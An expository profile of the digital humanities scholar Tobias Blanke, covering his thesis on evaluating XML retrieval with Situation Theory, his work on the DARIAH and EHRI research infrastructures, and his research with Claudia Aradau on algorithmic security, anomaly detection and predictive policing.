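# Tobias Blanke: from philosophy and digital humanities to the Amsterdam chair in AI and humanities

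## Doctorates in philosophy and computing science, to 2011

Tobias Blanke is a German scholar of digital humanities and artificial intelligence. He has held the chair in AI and humanities at the University of Amsterdam since August 2019 and previously worked at King's College London. His path is unusual because he took doctorates in both of the areas his present field combines, one in philosophy on the concept of evil and one in computing science on the logic of searching inside documents.

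Digital humanities uses computing to study texts, images, history and culture, and also studies computing with the methods of the humanities. Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that studies how to find the documents, or parts of documents, that answer a query. Web search is its most familiar product. A retrieval system builds an index, a reduced representation of what each document contains. When a user enters a query, the system estimates how likely each indexed document is to help and ranks the documents by that estimate.

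### Berlin, industry and London

*Digital Humanities Advisory Board*, a page from the European digitised manuscripts project DM2E, lists two PhDs for Blanke. The first, at the Free University of Berlin, was on how German philosophers conceived of evil. The second, at the University of Glasgow, was in computing science. The University of Amsterdam's announcement of his appointment in 2019 lists a single PhD "in Political Philosophy and Informatics". The older DM2E account is more plausible, since Blanke submitted the Glasgow thesis to a computing department and wrote it entirely about retrieval.

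In 2006 the Bielefeld publisher transcript published his book *Das Böse in der politischen Theorie*. The full title translates as "Evil in Political Theory: The Fear of Freedom in Kant, Hegel and Many Others". Its subject is close to that of his Berlin doctorate. Stümke's *»... erlöse uns von dem Bösen«*, an essay on evil in Protestant political ethics, sets aside the treatment of evil in political theory, such as Kant's remark that even a people of devils could found a state if they behaved rationally, and refers readers to Blanke for an overview. Stümke does not describe the book's argument, and its catalogue entry has no abstract, so only the title and subject can be stated with confidence.

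Before joining King's, Blanke also worked in the digital industries. *Tobias Blanke*, his biography on the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI) site, mentions lead development and analyst jobs at employers ranging from small media companies to a multinational investment bank. At the bank he was a data warehouse analyst, working with a database that gathers a firm's records for analysis.

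The second doctorate grew out of a master's dissertation at Queen Mary, University of London, with the retrieval researcher Mounia Lalmas. In *Theoretical evaluation of XML retrieval*, Blanke (2011) thanks Lalmas as his first supervisor and Keith van Rijsbergen, a pioneer of logical approaches to retrieval, for sharpening the work towards its end. EHRI gives the topic as "Semantic Logic for Information Retrieval", which describes the approach but is not the thesis title.

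### Searching for parts of documents

XML, the Extensible Markup Language, is a standard for marking the logical structure of a text. An article contains sections, which contain paragraphs, so the document forms a tree of nested elements. A conventional search engine ignores this tree and returns the whole article, while XML retrieval aims to return the smallest element that fully answers the query.

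The system has to choose whether to return a paragraph, a section or a whole article, because a paragraph may lack context and an article may make the answer hard to find. It also has to handle overlap. If a paragraph is relevant, so are the section and the article that contain it, and a system that doesn't account for this will return the same passage three times.

From 2002 the Initiative for the Evaluation of XML Retrieval, or INEX, gave research groups a common test. Its first collection held about 12,000 articles from the journals of the engineering association IEEE, and in 2006 INEX switched to the much larger English Wikipedia. INEX judged XML elements on exhaustivity, which is how fully an element satisfies the information need, and specificity, which is how closely it concentrates on that need.

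Tests of this kind traditionally measure precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. Both can be calculated only if someone knows which documents in the collection are relevant. They also count each candidate only as retrieved or not retrieved, which works poorly when candidates are nested inside one another. If one model scores higher than another, the experimenter still has to guess which of its assumptions made the difference. Blanke proposed expressing these assumptions in logic and comparing them directly, as a complement to the experiments.

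In 1971 William Cooper defined a stored sentence as logically relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of premises from which the answer follows. Van Rijsbergen turned this into an implication from document to query, and then into a probable implication, because neither a query nor an index captures everything its author meant. Blanke found both forms of implication too narrow for comparing models of different kinds. Strict implication underlies Boolean search, which had performed worse in experiments than other standard methods. Probability would favour probabilistic models, and it cannot express transitive reasoning in general, because a high probability of B given A, and of C given B, does not guarantee a high probability of C given A.

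He therefore chose a more abstract relation, aboutness, which holds when a document, or part of one, is about the subject of a query. Aboutness is a topical relation between two representations of information, whereas relevance depends on the user, who may already know the text or dislike it. A document must be about a query to be relevant to it, but aboutness alone is not enough.

Hui Fang and colleagues had tested retrieval formulas against intuitive constraints, such as how a score should respond when a rare query word occurs more often. When a formula violated a constraint, the violation suggested a possible repair. Blanke conceded that his framework was too abstract to suggest repairs so quickly, but argued that those constraints presuppose agreed ways of weighting words, which XML retrieval did not yet have.

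### Aboutness in Situation Theory

He expressed aboutness using Situation Theory, a mathematical theory of meaning that Jon Barwise and John Perry presented in 1983. It starts from information rather than truth. Its basic objects are situations, which are structured parts of the world, and infons, which are the items of information that hold in them. An infon has the form ⟨⟨R, a₁, …, aₙ; i⟩⟩, where i is 1 if the relation R holds between the objects a₁, …, aₙ and 0 if it does not. When Jack's bicycle has moved from the front of the house to the back, ⟨⟨being, bike, back; 1⟩⟩ and ⟨⟨being, bike, front; 0⟩⟩ both hold.

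In the thesis, every document, element and query is a situation, a set of infons derived from the index. The framework allows incomplete and contradictory information, so a text containing two opposed statements can still have a representation.

Theo Huibers and Peter Bruza had already defined aboutness in these terms. In their definition, one situation is about another if it is about at least one infon in it. Blanke showed why this fails for XML. Two documents that each consist of one paragraph inside one section share the infons that record this structure, so the definition would make them about each other even if one is on dogs and the other on cats. He replaced the single infon with a subsituation, a part of a situation that has content and therefore meaning. An element is exhaustively about a query if it is about some subsituation of the query. It is specifically about the query if the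 query is about some subsituation of the element.

The order of the two terms now matters because "the element is about the query" expresses exhaustivity, while "the query is about the element" expresses specificity. A model in which aboutness always holds in both directions cannot distinguish a complete answer from a focused one.

### From a model to its rules

Blanke's method has four steps. He translates a model's index into infons, tests which rules of reasoning the model obeys, looks for its limiting cases (a document that is about every query, say, or about none), and compares it with a reference model. The second step does most of the work. Write S ⊗ U for the combination of two situations. Four of the rules are:

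- **Left Monotonic Union:** if S is about T, then S ⊗ U is about T.
- **Right Monotonic Union:** if S is about T, then S is about T ⊗ U.
- **Context-Free And:** if S is about T and S is about U, then S is about T ⊗ U.
- **Cut:** if S ⊗ T is about U and S is about T, then S alone is about U.

Left Monotonic Union means that a document about a query remains about it when more text is added to the document. This property is questionable, since a user searching for "water" does not want documents about "watermelon".

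Rules that look harmless individually can also combine to make every situation about every other. Suppose that every situation is about itself, including the empty one, ∅. Then ∅ is about ∅, and by Left Monotonic Union ∅ ⊗ T is about ∅. If aboutness is symmetric, ∅ is about ∅ ⊗ T. By Left Monotonic Union again, ∅ ⊗ S is about ∅ ⊗ T. The empty parts add nothing, so S is about T for any S and T. Blanke blocks the proof by restricting the first assumption to situations that contain an infon.

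The vector space model, a classic method for retrieving whole documents, shows how a scoring formula can be translated into rules. It represents documents and queries as lists of index terms and scores a pair by the cosine of the angle between them. In the simplest version, a document is about a query if the score exceeds zero, which happens exactly when they share a term. Aboutness is therefore symmetric. Both monotonic rules hold because adding terms to either side cannot remove the shared one. Transitivity fails because {house, garden} shares a term with {house, garage}, which shares one with {garage, car}, but the first and last share none. If the score must instead exceed a positive threshold, the monotonic rules hold only conditionally, because added terms can lower the score below that threshold.

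### When aboutness passes from a part to the whole

Blanke calls the reference model "pure type" XML retrieval. He took the term from the sociologist Max Weber, whose ideal types exaggerate one feature of a phenomenon so that real cases can be compared with the exaggerated version. Blanke's model exaggerates structure. An element is exhaustively about a query if it contains all the query's infons, for both structure and words. It is specifically about the query if it contains no other infons.

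One example in the thesis is an article with one section and two paragraphs. The paragraphs read "The garden is behind that door." and "You arrive at a courtyard with a garden." The translation yields twelve infons. Four give the elements' types, three give their parent-child relations, and five hold the index terms. For instance, ⟨⟨Parent, i2, i4; 1⟩⟩ records that the section i2 contains the second paragraph, i4, and ⟨⟨Value, courtyard, i4; 1⟩⟩ records that this paragraph contains the word "courtyard".

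Suppose that a user now searches for a paragraph with the terms "arrive", "garden" and "courtyard".

| Element | Index terms | Exhaustive? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paragraph | garden, door | No | No |
| Second paragraph | arrive, garden, courtyard | Yes | Yes |
| Section | all of the above | Yes | No |
| Article | all of the above | Yes | No |

Exhaustivity always passes upward. The section consists of the second paragraph plus other material, and under Left Monotonic Union an exhaustive element stays exhaustive when material is added. The same rule applies from the section to the article. Specificity stops at the paragraph because the section also contains "door", which is not in the query. For specificity, the rules put the query on the left and the element on the right, so extending it to the section would require Right Monotonic Union, which the pure type does not obey.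 The pure type does obey Context-Free And, so if the query had also covered the first paragraph, specificity would have extended to the two paragraphs together.

### Five models and the INEX results

Blanke applied these steps to five models that had done well at INEX. One adapts the vector space model by keeping a separate index for each kind of element. Two are language models in the older sense, which estimate word probabilities from a text. The other two were new designs for XML. Gardens Point combines evidence from content and structure, and a contextualisation model averages an element's weight with those of the elements around it.

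Almost none of the models closely matches the pure type in its reasoning. None satisfies Cut, so an element is not guaranteed to remain about a query when the system trims it to a smaller relevant part. All except Gardens Point support Right Monotonic Union, at least conditionally. Most of the designers had adapted a method for whole documents, and thresholds were the most successful adaptation.

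Blanke then used these profiles to explain scores from INEX 2005. In the FetchBrowse task, systems had to find relevant articles and then rank the relevant elements within each. Under the scoring that favoured exhaustive answers, the best vector space run reached 0.0180 and the best Gardens Point run 0.0164. Under the strict scoring, which favoured specific answers, Gardens Point beat the other models he examined, even though it fully supports Left Monotonic Union and should therefore favour large elements. Blanke attributed this result to its lack of Right Monotonic Union. Without that property, a small, focused element does not automatically pass its specificity to a larger one.

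The explanation fits, but it came after the result, and one of the model's two notable properties suggested the opposite result. Gardens Point was also the only model without Right Monotonic Union, so any other peculiarity of its design could have produced the same ranking. The argument is also somewhat circular, because Blanke built the pure type from INEX's two dimensions, and a model close to that type should do well in a test that scores them. He was modest about such explanations and called them a snapshot.

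Blanke's account of the contextualisation model is easier to accept. He argued that, within a single article, averaging an element with its ancestors blurs the differences that a system has to find in this task. The model's three runs reached 0.0072, 0.0071 and 0.0071 under the first scoring, although they averaged in different amounts of the surrounding document.

The thesis appeared as a book the following year, under the title *Using Situation Theory to evaluate XML Retrieval* (2012).

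## King's College London and European research infrastructures

Blanke was already working at King's College London when he finished the Glasgow thesis. The earliest dated evidence of him there is a December 2006 conference paper, *The Arts and Humanities e-Science Initiative in the UK*, which he wrote with Stuart Dunn, a research fellow at the Arts and Humanities e-Science Support Centre. The Support Centre was new at King's that year and was funded by the Joint Information Systems Committee, according to Britain's Digital Curation Centre. In an undated set of slides, *E-Wissenschaft*, Blanke gave two addresses, the Support Centre and the Centre for e-Research. The Open Planets Foundation's *King’s College London Centre for e-Research* records that the Centre for e-Research had been the executive of a national data service for the arts and humanities until 2008.

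His later posts are harder to date. The biography on the EHRI site lists him as senior lecturer and director of the MA in Digital Asset and Media Management, a degree on how the content industries handle digital material. The biography describes the EU's Horizon 2020 programme, which began in 2014, as "upcoming", so it was probably written in 2013 or earlier. When the University of Amsterdam announced his appointment in 2019, he was Professor of Social and Cultural Informatics and head of the Department of Digital Humanities.

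Four King's colleagues recur in the publication list on Blanke's University of Amsterdam profile, *Prof. T. (Tobias) Blanke*. He wrote about the e-science programme with Dunn. Mark Hedges, a mathematician who had spent 17 years in software consultancy, worked with him on data storage and the basic activities of scholarship. Michael Bryant joined them on software for reading scanned historical documents and later worked with Blanke on EHRI's database. Blanke and Sheila Anderson considered what an infrastructure for the humanities should be.

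### What e-science offered the humanities

E-science was the British term in the 2000s for research that used shared networks of computers and data. Its characteristic technology was the grid, which pools the resources of many institutions. Computational grids pool processing power for tasks such as large simulations, while data grids let researchers use collections held in different places as if they were a single collection.

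The humanities came late to grid funding because they could not apply until they had their own research council, Blanke explained in TextGrid's undated *Interview Tobias Blanke*. That council and two other funders launched an arts and humanities initiative in 2005. Two years later, it awarded seven grants totalling £2 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Digital boost for work of arts*.

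Researchers at the Support Centre described the early results in *Digital Humanities Quarterly Special Cluster on Arts and Humanities e-Science* (2009). Some projects, such as Melissa Terras's work on census records, needed computing power, but most scholars were more interested in collaborating, searching archives differently and connecting separate data sets. Methods from the natural sciences could not be applied unchanged, because people rather than instruments had produced the data, which made it fuzzy and inconsistent, and because a work of performing art might exist only as an event.

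Blanke told TextGrid, a German project that built shared tools for textual scholars, that promoters of grid computing had expected researchers to reinvent scholarship once the right technology was in place. "But it seldom works like that," he said, because applying a technology is also a social matter. He thought the humanities had avoided the inflated expectations of the early years by starting late. He admired TextGrid because a community of textual researchers already wanted it.

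He also compared human and machine readers. People were much better at perceiving things, he said, because artificial intelligence had not come far in resolving complex relationships into simpler ones. Machines could work through far more text, and more consistently, because a computer always applies the same algorithm, while a person may choose each relevant passage for a different reason. This contrast doesn't describe today's language models well, since they can interpret long and difficult texts but may answer the same question differently each time.

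### Scholarly primitives

If installing technology does not attract scholars, an infrastructure has to start from what they already do. In 2000 the literary scholar John Unsworth proposed the term "scholarly primitives" for basic functions common to research in every discipline and period. Carole Palmer and colleagues drew up their own list in 2009. Blanke and Hedges adapted that list in *Scholarly primitives* (2013) as a framework for building infrastructure, and Anderson and Blanke modified it again for Holocaust research in *Infrastructure as intermeditation* (2015).

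| Version | Main activities |
|---|---|
| Unsworth, 2000 | Discovering, annotating, comparing, referring, sampling, illustrating, representing |
| Palmer and colleagues, 2009 | Searching, collecting, reading, writing, collaborating |
| Blanke and Hedges, 2013 | Discovering, collecting, comparing, delivering, collaborating |
| Anderson and Blanke, 2015 | Searching, collecting, reading, collaborating, with note-taking and translating across them all |

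Each activity breaks down into smaller acts. Discovering, for example, includes browsing and "chaining", or following a reference from one source to the next. Developers can then build a service for each act. In *Humanities e-Science*, Blanke and Hedges (2010) had already described the King's projects as parts of a "production line" that ran from the creation of digital sources to the publication and reuse of results.

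Scholarly primitives are attractive because a historian and a philologist can share a service for comparing texts even if their methods differ. But the lists of primitives change with the field and the people who draw them up. The 2013 version dropped reading, and Anderson and Blanke restored it because archival researchers read, assess and reread while they search. The primitives are better understood as a checklist for interviewing users than as the universal functions Unsworth had in mind.

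### DARIAH

DARIAH, the Digital Research Infrastructure for the Arts and Humanities, took this kind of work to the European level. Four institutions began planning it in January 2006, and the first European roadmap for research infrastructures included it later that year. According to DARIAH, its preparatory project ran from 2008 to 2011 and a transition phase from 2011 to 2013.

The planners wanted DARIAH to become a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), a legal form the EU had introduced in 2009. An ERIC's members are countries, so setting one up takes diplomacy. *DARIAH-EU Annual Report 2012* (Chambers, Romary and colleagues, 2013) explains that France, the host, needed the agreement of its ministries of research, finance, culture and foreign affairs. Lawyers from three countries also had to settle the wording of a VAT exemption. France submitted the first application in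 October 2012, and the organisers hoped to complete the process in 2013.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 6 August 2014* came into force on 15 August and established DARIAH with 15 founding members, not including Britain. On 5 September the members' General Assembly unanimously appointed three directors, as EHRI's *Launching DARIAH-ERIC* (2014) reports. They were Blanke, Laurent Romary of the French computing institute Inria, and Conny Kristel of NIOD, the Dutch institute for war, Holocaust and genocide studies.

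The directors worked part-time and managed day-to-day operations with support from a coordination office. Their organisation connected national initiatives and offered training, data sharing and long-term preservation. Chambers and colleagues had wanted funded projects to innovate and DARIAH to consolidate the results.

Much of DARIAH's activity took place in working groups, on subjects ranging from digital annotation to a register of courses. *Crowds for Clouds* (Blanke, Kristel and Romary, 2016) describes three stages in a group's work. Members first wrote a concept and gathered participants, then implemented the concept and brought in outside communities. Finally, DARIAH hosted and funded the result as a service.

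The University of Amsterdam dates Blanke's directorship of DARIAH from 2012 to 2016, although he was formally appointed only in 2014. Both start dates can be right, because DARIAH had a board of directors before it had legal status. The biography from 2013 or earlier already calls him a director, and he co-wrote the 2012 annual report. He and Kristel left the board at the end of 2016 but kept their EHRI posts, according to EHRI's *Two New Directors for DARIAH* (2016). DARIAH entered its operational phase in September 2019. By 2024 it had grown to 22 member countries, with partners in nine others.

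### Scattered archives and the EHRI portal

Blanke had served on EHRI's executive since 2010. EHRI had a narrower task than DARIAH. Evidence of the Holocaust lies in national archives, museums, small local institutions and private collections across Europe, Israel and the United States, and not always where a researcher would look. Anderson and Blanke give the example of the Terezín camp, in today's Czech Republic. Important collections on the camp are at NIOD in Amsterdam because one of its first historians was a friend of NIOD's founding director. Yad Vashem in Jerusalem and the Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington have spent years copying documents from elsewhere, so the same item may exist in several places.

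EHRI began with descriptions of collections because digitising everything was not realistic. NIOD alone held about 2.5 kilometres of archives, of which 2% was digitised, and its target for 2016 was 7%. The EHRI portal combines catalogue entries from partner institutions with new entries from EHRI's own investigations. A historian can search it for the departure of Dutch prisoners to Terezín, for example, and learn which archives to visit, even if none of the documents have been scanned.

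The project ran an online survey of users' needs from October 2011 to May 2012, and received 277 responses. The team also interviewed 15 researchers and eight archivists and librarians, and sorted the answers by scholarly primitive. More than half of the researchers said they made an effort to build a relationship with an archivist. Around two-thirds of survey respondents wanted to know what colleagues were working on, and almost as many were willing to share information about their own work.

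The interviews also showed that researchers did a great deal of private cataloguing. One researcher kept a database of people, another of aliases and a third of institutions, because a single archive had produced too many names to remember. These indexes rarely reached the archive. More than 90% of the organisations interviewed had collections with access restrictions, and over half had large amounts of uncatalogued material. These percentages come from only eight interviews on the archive side, but they explain why researchers depended so heavily on archivists.

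Criticism on this point had come from within the project. In *The Missing Voice*, Speck and Links (2013) used interviews with archivists at EHRI's partner institutions to argue that theories of research infrastructure had paid too little attention to archivists. Archivists mediate between scholars and documents, and a search engine does not replace their knowledge. Anderson and Blanke reached a similar conclusion. The historians in their study preferred archivists who knew the history of the sources to those who concentrated on managing information.

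The EHRI team chose Neo4j, an open-source graph database first released in 2010, to hold the descriptions. A conventional database stores records in tables whose columns are fixed in advance, which is awkward when every archive catalogues differently and new material keeps arriving. A graph database stores items as nodes and the relationships between them as links. An archive can be linked to its collections and each collection to its files, which preserves the archival hierarchy. A researcher's note can be attached to any of them, and a link can connect a document in Amsterdam to a copy in Jerusalem. Anderson and Blanke found graphs much more flexible than the alternatives, though they thought the claim by Neo4j's advocates that graphs need no agreed schema at all was too strong.

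Descriptions help a researcher find a file, but searching its contents requires optical character recognition (OCR), in which software turns page images into text and makes some mistakes. Blanke, Bryant and Hedges had developed open-source OCR for small historical archives. In 2012 Rodriquez, Bryant, Blanke and Luszczynska tested the next step, named entity recognition, in which software picks out the names of people, places and organisations. They marked the names in typewritten documents from the mid-twentieth century by hand, ran several tools on both the raw OCR output and a corrected version, and compared the results with the hand-marked names. Using both versions let them separate errors caused by bad scans from those the tools would have made anyway. The comparison mattered to archives with little money, which would otherwise have to pay people to correct the text first.

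### The dispute over large infrastructures

Joris van Zundert, a Dutch digital humanist, thought that organisations like DARIAH were a dead end. He had spent five years running Interedition, a network that built tools for scholarly editions. In *If You Build It, Will We Come?* (2012), he predicted that the big projects would end up like highways that connect nothing to nowhere.

His main argument is that an infrastructure for the whole of the humanities needs a data model that suits everyone, so its designers make the model more abstract until it is too vague to be useful to anyone. Even treating a text as a series of tokens, or roughly words, causes problems for languages that do not put spaces between words and for questions about typography. Standards run into the same difficulty. The guidelines of the Text Encoding Initiative may be the most successful standard in the field, but they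 succeeded by letting projects add their own definitions. When an American project called MONK combined texts from several university libraries, the texts proved incompatible.

Van Zundert also objected to planning research years ahead. DARIAH's preparatory phase took 30 months, during which Apple introduced the iPad. In a Dutch project on scholarly correspondence, most of the technologies listed as essential in the original plan were dead ends, although reviewers had given the plan their highest ratings. He preferred "sprints" of up to three weeks, in which a researcher and a few developers build something, try it and decide what to do next. He wanted the resulting tools to be small web services that scholars could chain together, and he thought a tool should be abandoned if it lost its users.

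He claimed that such projects had already produced more new tools than any of the large ones, but his evidence was a list of examples and a conference talk rather than a count. Small services also had problems. Interedition's online tool chain for comparing versions of a text responded too slowly on its host, so the team also released the software as a program that users could run on their own computers.

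The article appeared in an issue of *Historical Social Research* that grew out of a seminar in Cologne. The seminar's convener, Thaller, warned more mildly in *Controversies around the Digital Humanities* (2012) that a focus on infrastructure could obscure the analytical methods and tools that drive research. In their contribution, *Taking the long view* (2012), Anderson and Blanke assessed what had and had not worked when the humanities adopted the e-science model of big data and big structures. They proposed a "digital ecosystem" specific to the humanities, a loose association of services and activities in place of one central system.

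Blanke developed this idea in *Digital Asset Ecosystems* (2014), a book that Amsterdam's announcement dates to 2015. It compares the internet to a natural environment, with crowds of people as the populations and the platforms or "clouds" they work on as the habitats. Services develop around the two together. One of his examples was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people small sums for tasks that computers do badly, such as labelling images, and delivers the results through the same interface as Amazon's computing services. On this view, people are part of the infrastructure as well as its users.

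In *Crowds for Clouds*, Blanke, Kristel and Romary used the idea to reply to van Zundert. They argued that the "open platforms" and "agile processes" he demanded were what Anderson and Blanke had meant by an ecosystem, and that DARIAH's working groups were an example. They added that standards could help researchers as well as constrain them, since archaeologists needed standards to exchange data. They also admitted that experiments at King's with linking humanities data sets had given mixed results. The links were hard to produce, and people found heavily linked information confusing.

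Some of this reply is weak. The chapter opens by noting that humanities infrastructures had won European money, taking two of the ten places in a Horizon 2020 call that drew over 60 proposals. That is evidence of what funders thought, but van Zundert had asked whether scholars would use the infrastructures. The chapter also recommends online marketplaces and data-analysis competitions as models for the humanities, while conceding that volunteers would have to replace paid participants. Payment is a large part of why people take part in the commercial versions.

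The 2015 study of Holocaust researchers makes a better case, because it starts from a need that users described. Anderson and Blanke argued that infrastructures should grow in small steps out of the existing practices of archives and scholars, which is close to van Zundert's principle. A three-week sprint probably could not have produced the EHRI portal, because the work consisted largely of finding collections, persuading institutions to share their catalogues and reconciling descriptions that were not written to fit together. It also had to continue as new collections came to light. Van Zundert's objection is stronger against shared tools for analysis, where each research question may need its own model. Even he wanted one large common investment, an academic cloud that would give every scholar storage and computing power.

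## Research with Claudia Aradau on data, algorithms and security

While building infrastructures for archives, Blanke also wrote about what states do with large collections of data. His co-author was Claudia Aradau, professor of international politics at King's College London, whose work on security ranges from counter-terrorism and border control to how governments prepare for dangers they can't yet identify. Like Blanke, she had changed fields, moving from English and French to political science and then to international relations. In *Algorithmic Reason*, Aradau and Blanke (2022) partly credit these changes of field for their ability to work together.

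Aradau and Blanke's first joint publication was "Governing circulation", a 2010 chapter on the biopolitics of security. Biopolitics is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for governing people as a population, using knowledge about their births, health and movements. Foucault understood government as any attempt to shape how people conduct themselves, and Aradau and Blanke keep that definition in their later joint work. Blanke's University of Amsterdam profile lists joint publications up to 2023, when Aradau, Blanke and I. Hussain published an article on making data visualisations as a way of contesting security practices.

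### Needles in haystacks

In 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed secret documents from American and British intelligence agencies. Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), justified mass surveillance by comparing it to looking for a needle in a haystack. The security technologist Bruce Schneier had used the same image in 2003 to argue against mass surveillance, since adding hay does not make the needle easier to find.

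Aradau (2015), in *The signature of security*, argued that prediction from big data is closer to divination than to detective work. She compared it to the "pseudo-rationality" of astrology and thought that the usual methods of criticism were ineffective against it. Aradau and Blanke (2015) took a more technical approach in *The (Big) Data-security assemblage*. They observed that critics had concentrated on the social, political and legal challenges to data-driven security. They turned to debates among computer scientists and argued that data should be studied in its own right rather than accepted as knowledge.

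In "Politics of prediction" (2017), Blanke and Aradau coined the term "betweenness" for the way algorithms interpret the distances between data points. Most of their later political argument depends on this technical idea.

### How a person becomes a point

An algorithm compares people by their features, which are properties that can be expressed as numbers. Each feature is an axis of an abstract space, and each person is a point in it. The vector space model in Blanke's Glasgow thesis treated documents in much the same way. A search engine looks for the documents closest to a query, whereas a security agency may look for the person furthest from everyone else. The book draws on van Rijsbergen's later work on the geometry of retrieval.

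The following numbers are invented for illustration. They describe five phone users by two features, the number of nights they spent away from home last month and the number of times they changed SIM card.

| User | Nights away | SIM changes | Distance to nearest other user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

E's nearest neighbour is D, at a distance of √((5 − 2)² + (5 − 1)²) = √25 = 5. If the system flags anyone whose nearest neighbour is more than four units away, it flags E. But E can stop being flagged without doing anything differently. If the analyst leaves out SIM changes, the distance falls to 3, which is below the threshold. The same happens if a sixth user with five nights away and four SIM changes joins the data, because E then has a neighbour one unit away.

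Real systems use many more features, and the amount of data needed to fill the space grows exponentially with their number. With hundreds of features, nobody can picture the space or the line that divides it. Aradau and Blanke therefore use "decision" in its etymological sense of a cut. The cut depends on many small choices about features, data and distances, none of which looks like a decision about a person.

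### Anomalies and drone strikes

In *Governing others*, Aradau and Blanke (2017) asked how anomaly detection makes a dangerous "other" knowable in large amounts of data. Intelligence agencies had traditionally relied on contact chaining, where an analyst starts with a known suspect and follows that person's calls. Anomaly detection searches for any point or pattern that differs from the rest of the data, so it doesn't need an initial suspect.

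After the shooting at the Fort Hood army base in Texas in 2009, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA estimated that one year of data on the base's 65,000 personnel would produce about 4.7 billion links between 15 million nodes. The agency knew of no established technique that could find anomalies in a network that large with an acceptable number of false alarms.

Aradau and Blanke took the distinction between "abnormal" and "anomaly" from Georges Canguilhem, a historian of medicine. "Abnormal" implies that someone has broken a norm, while "anomaly" comes from a Greek word for uneven ground and originally described only an irregularity. Statisticians often discard such irregularities as noise, but security agencies treat them as leads, although an unusual pattern may have an innocent explanation.

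Their main example is SKYNET, an NSA programme that analysed mobile phone records from Pakistan for patterns such as travel and frequent changes of SIM card or handset. Slides that Snowden disclosed identified Ahmad Zaidan as a member of both Al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. They also correctly recorded that he worked for Al Jazeera. He was its Islamabad bureau chief, and a journalist who interviews militants may well have travel and phone patterns similar to a courier's.

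In 2017 Zaidan and another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued the US government, claiming it had wrongly put them on a kill list. Kareem, an American citizen, said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in Syria. Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claims because he had not adequately alleged a link between SKYNET and the list. She found Kareem's claim plausible but dismissed it in 2019, after the government invoked state secrets. An appeals court later held that Kareem's claim was not plausible, because many forces were active where the strikes took place.

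Aradau and Blanke use the political philosopher Achille Mbembe's term "nanoracism" for what happened to the two men. Mbembe meant a racism of small everyday gestures. Aradau and Blanke extend the term to systems that never mention race but expose some people to premature death through tiny discrepancies in data. Someone the state targets as an anomaly belongs to no recognised group and so has difficulty claiming discrimination.

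The lawsuit is better evidence about secrecy than about geometry. Zaidan lost because he couldn't connect one secret programme to another, and he would have had the same problem if an analyst had picked him by hand. Part of the unequal treatment began when the NSA chose to collect phone records in Pakistan, before any distances were calculated.

### Teenagers' phones and refugees' apps

Blanke was also studying commercial data collection with his colleagues Jennifer Pybus, Mark Coté and Giles Greenway in the project "Our Data Ourselves". They worked with Young Rewired State, an organisation for young people interested in coding. Twenty participants aged 14 to 17 received smartphones with six months of data and joined the researchers at hackathons, where programmers and non-programmers examined the phones together.

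The team at King's built an app called MobileMiner for this purpose. It recorded the cell towers that each phone connected to and regularly checked which network connections each app had opened. Matching the towers against a public database gave the phone's approximate locations. MobileMiner made this possible without asking for access to the phone's location system, so other apps could track a phone in the same way.

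The participants then grouped the locations with a simple clustering algorithm. One teenager had visited three British cities with major universities in two days, and confirmed that the trips were to university open days. A marketer could have inferred this without knowing anything the teenager had said or searched for. The exercise showed what companies could learn from such data, but not what they actually did with it.

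In "Acts of digital parasitism" (2019), Aradau, Blanke and Greenway applied similar methods to apps that humanitarian organisations had made for refugees. They "hacked" the apps, taking them apart to see which outside services they used. Modern apps rely on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or functions from another. Through an API, a charity can use a large technology company's map or login page instead of building its own.

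This convenience makes humanitarian organisations dependent on those companies. The book develops the argument to explain how platforms grow. A platform divides itself into small services that others can use, which extends it into their products. Aradau and Blanke therefore think "data leakage" is the wrong term for the movement of data between apps and platforms, because this movement is how the system normally works. A better privacy policy would not end the humanitarian organisations' dependence on the companies.

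### *Algorithmic Reason*

In their 2022 book, Aradau and Blanke connect these studies and ask why such different problems now receive the same kind of answer. Police forces, for example, use algorithms to predict crime, and Save the Children worked with the Boston Consulting Group on software to predict how long people would remain displaced. Aradau and Blanke define algorithmic reason as the shared way of reasoning that makes these practices possible and holds them together. It lets algorithms govern both individuals and populations, and draws lines between "self" and "other".

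Two operations characterise it. The first is decomposing large things into small ones and recomposing them. Nineteenth-century statisticians could combine individuals into averages but had difficulty getting back from an average to a particular person. Algorithms are meant to work in both directions, as when Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy, used Facebook data to aim political messages at small groups of voters. The second is partitioning, which divides a feature space as described above.

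| Part | Chapter | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalities | Knowledge | Cambridge Analytica |
| | Decision | Predictive policing in Chicago |
| Materializations | Others | SKYNET and drone strikes |
| | Platforms | Humanitarian apps |
| | Value | Spotify's patents |
| Interventions | Ethics | Google employees' protest against military AI |
| | Accountability | Facial recognition |
| | International | Facebook and Germany's law on hate speech |

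Each chapter starts from what the philosopher Jacques Rancière calls a "scene". Aradau and Blanke use the term for a dispute that brings people, documents and technologies together and changes what the public can see or question. It might be a lawsuit, a leak or a trade fair. The method lets them treat engineers, activists and workers as participants with their own knowledge, and it suits an investigation in which much of the evidence is secret. But the disputes they chose were disruptive, and the method is less suited to systems that people use every day without complaint, where algorithms may govern most effectively.

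### Rebuilding a policing algorithm

The most detailed case is predictive policing. PredPol, the best-known company in the field, kept its software secret, so critics had to make assumptions about how it worked. To answer accusations of bias, a competitor, CivicScape, published its code but not its data. Aradau and Blanke downloaded Chicago's public record of reported crimes since 2001, which has 22 features, and rebuilt part of the process.

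They first grouped past crimes by location. A heat map showed three hotspots, although the crimes were spread across the city. They then trained a decision tree, an algorithm that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to predict whether the police were likely to record an incident at each possible location in Chicago. The tree was less than 80% accurate. It found two of the three hotspots, missed the one in the inner city and suggested some new ones.

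They produced more than 100 partitions with different algorithms. The best was well over 85% accurate, and latitude and longitude were among the strongest predictors. But accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is useful, as they explain in a later chapter. A program that never identifies a thief is useless, yet it is 99.9% accurate in a crowd of 10,000 people with ten thieves.

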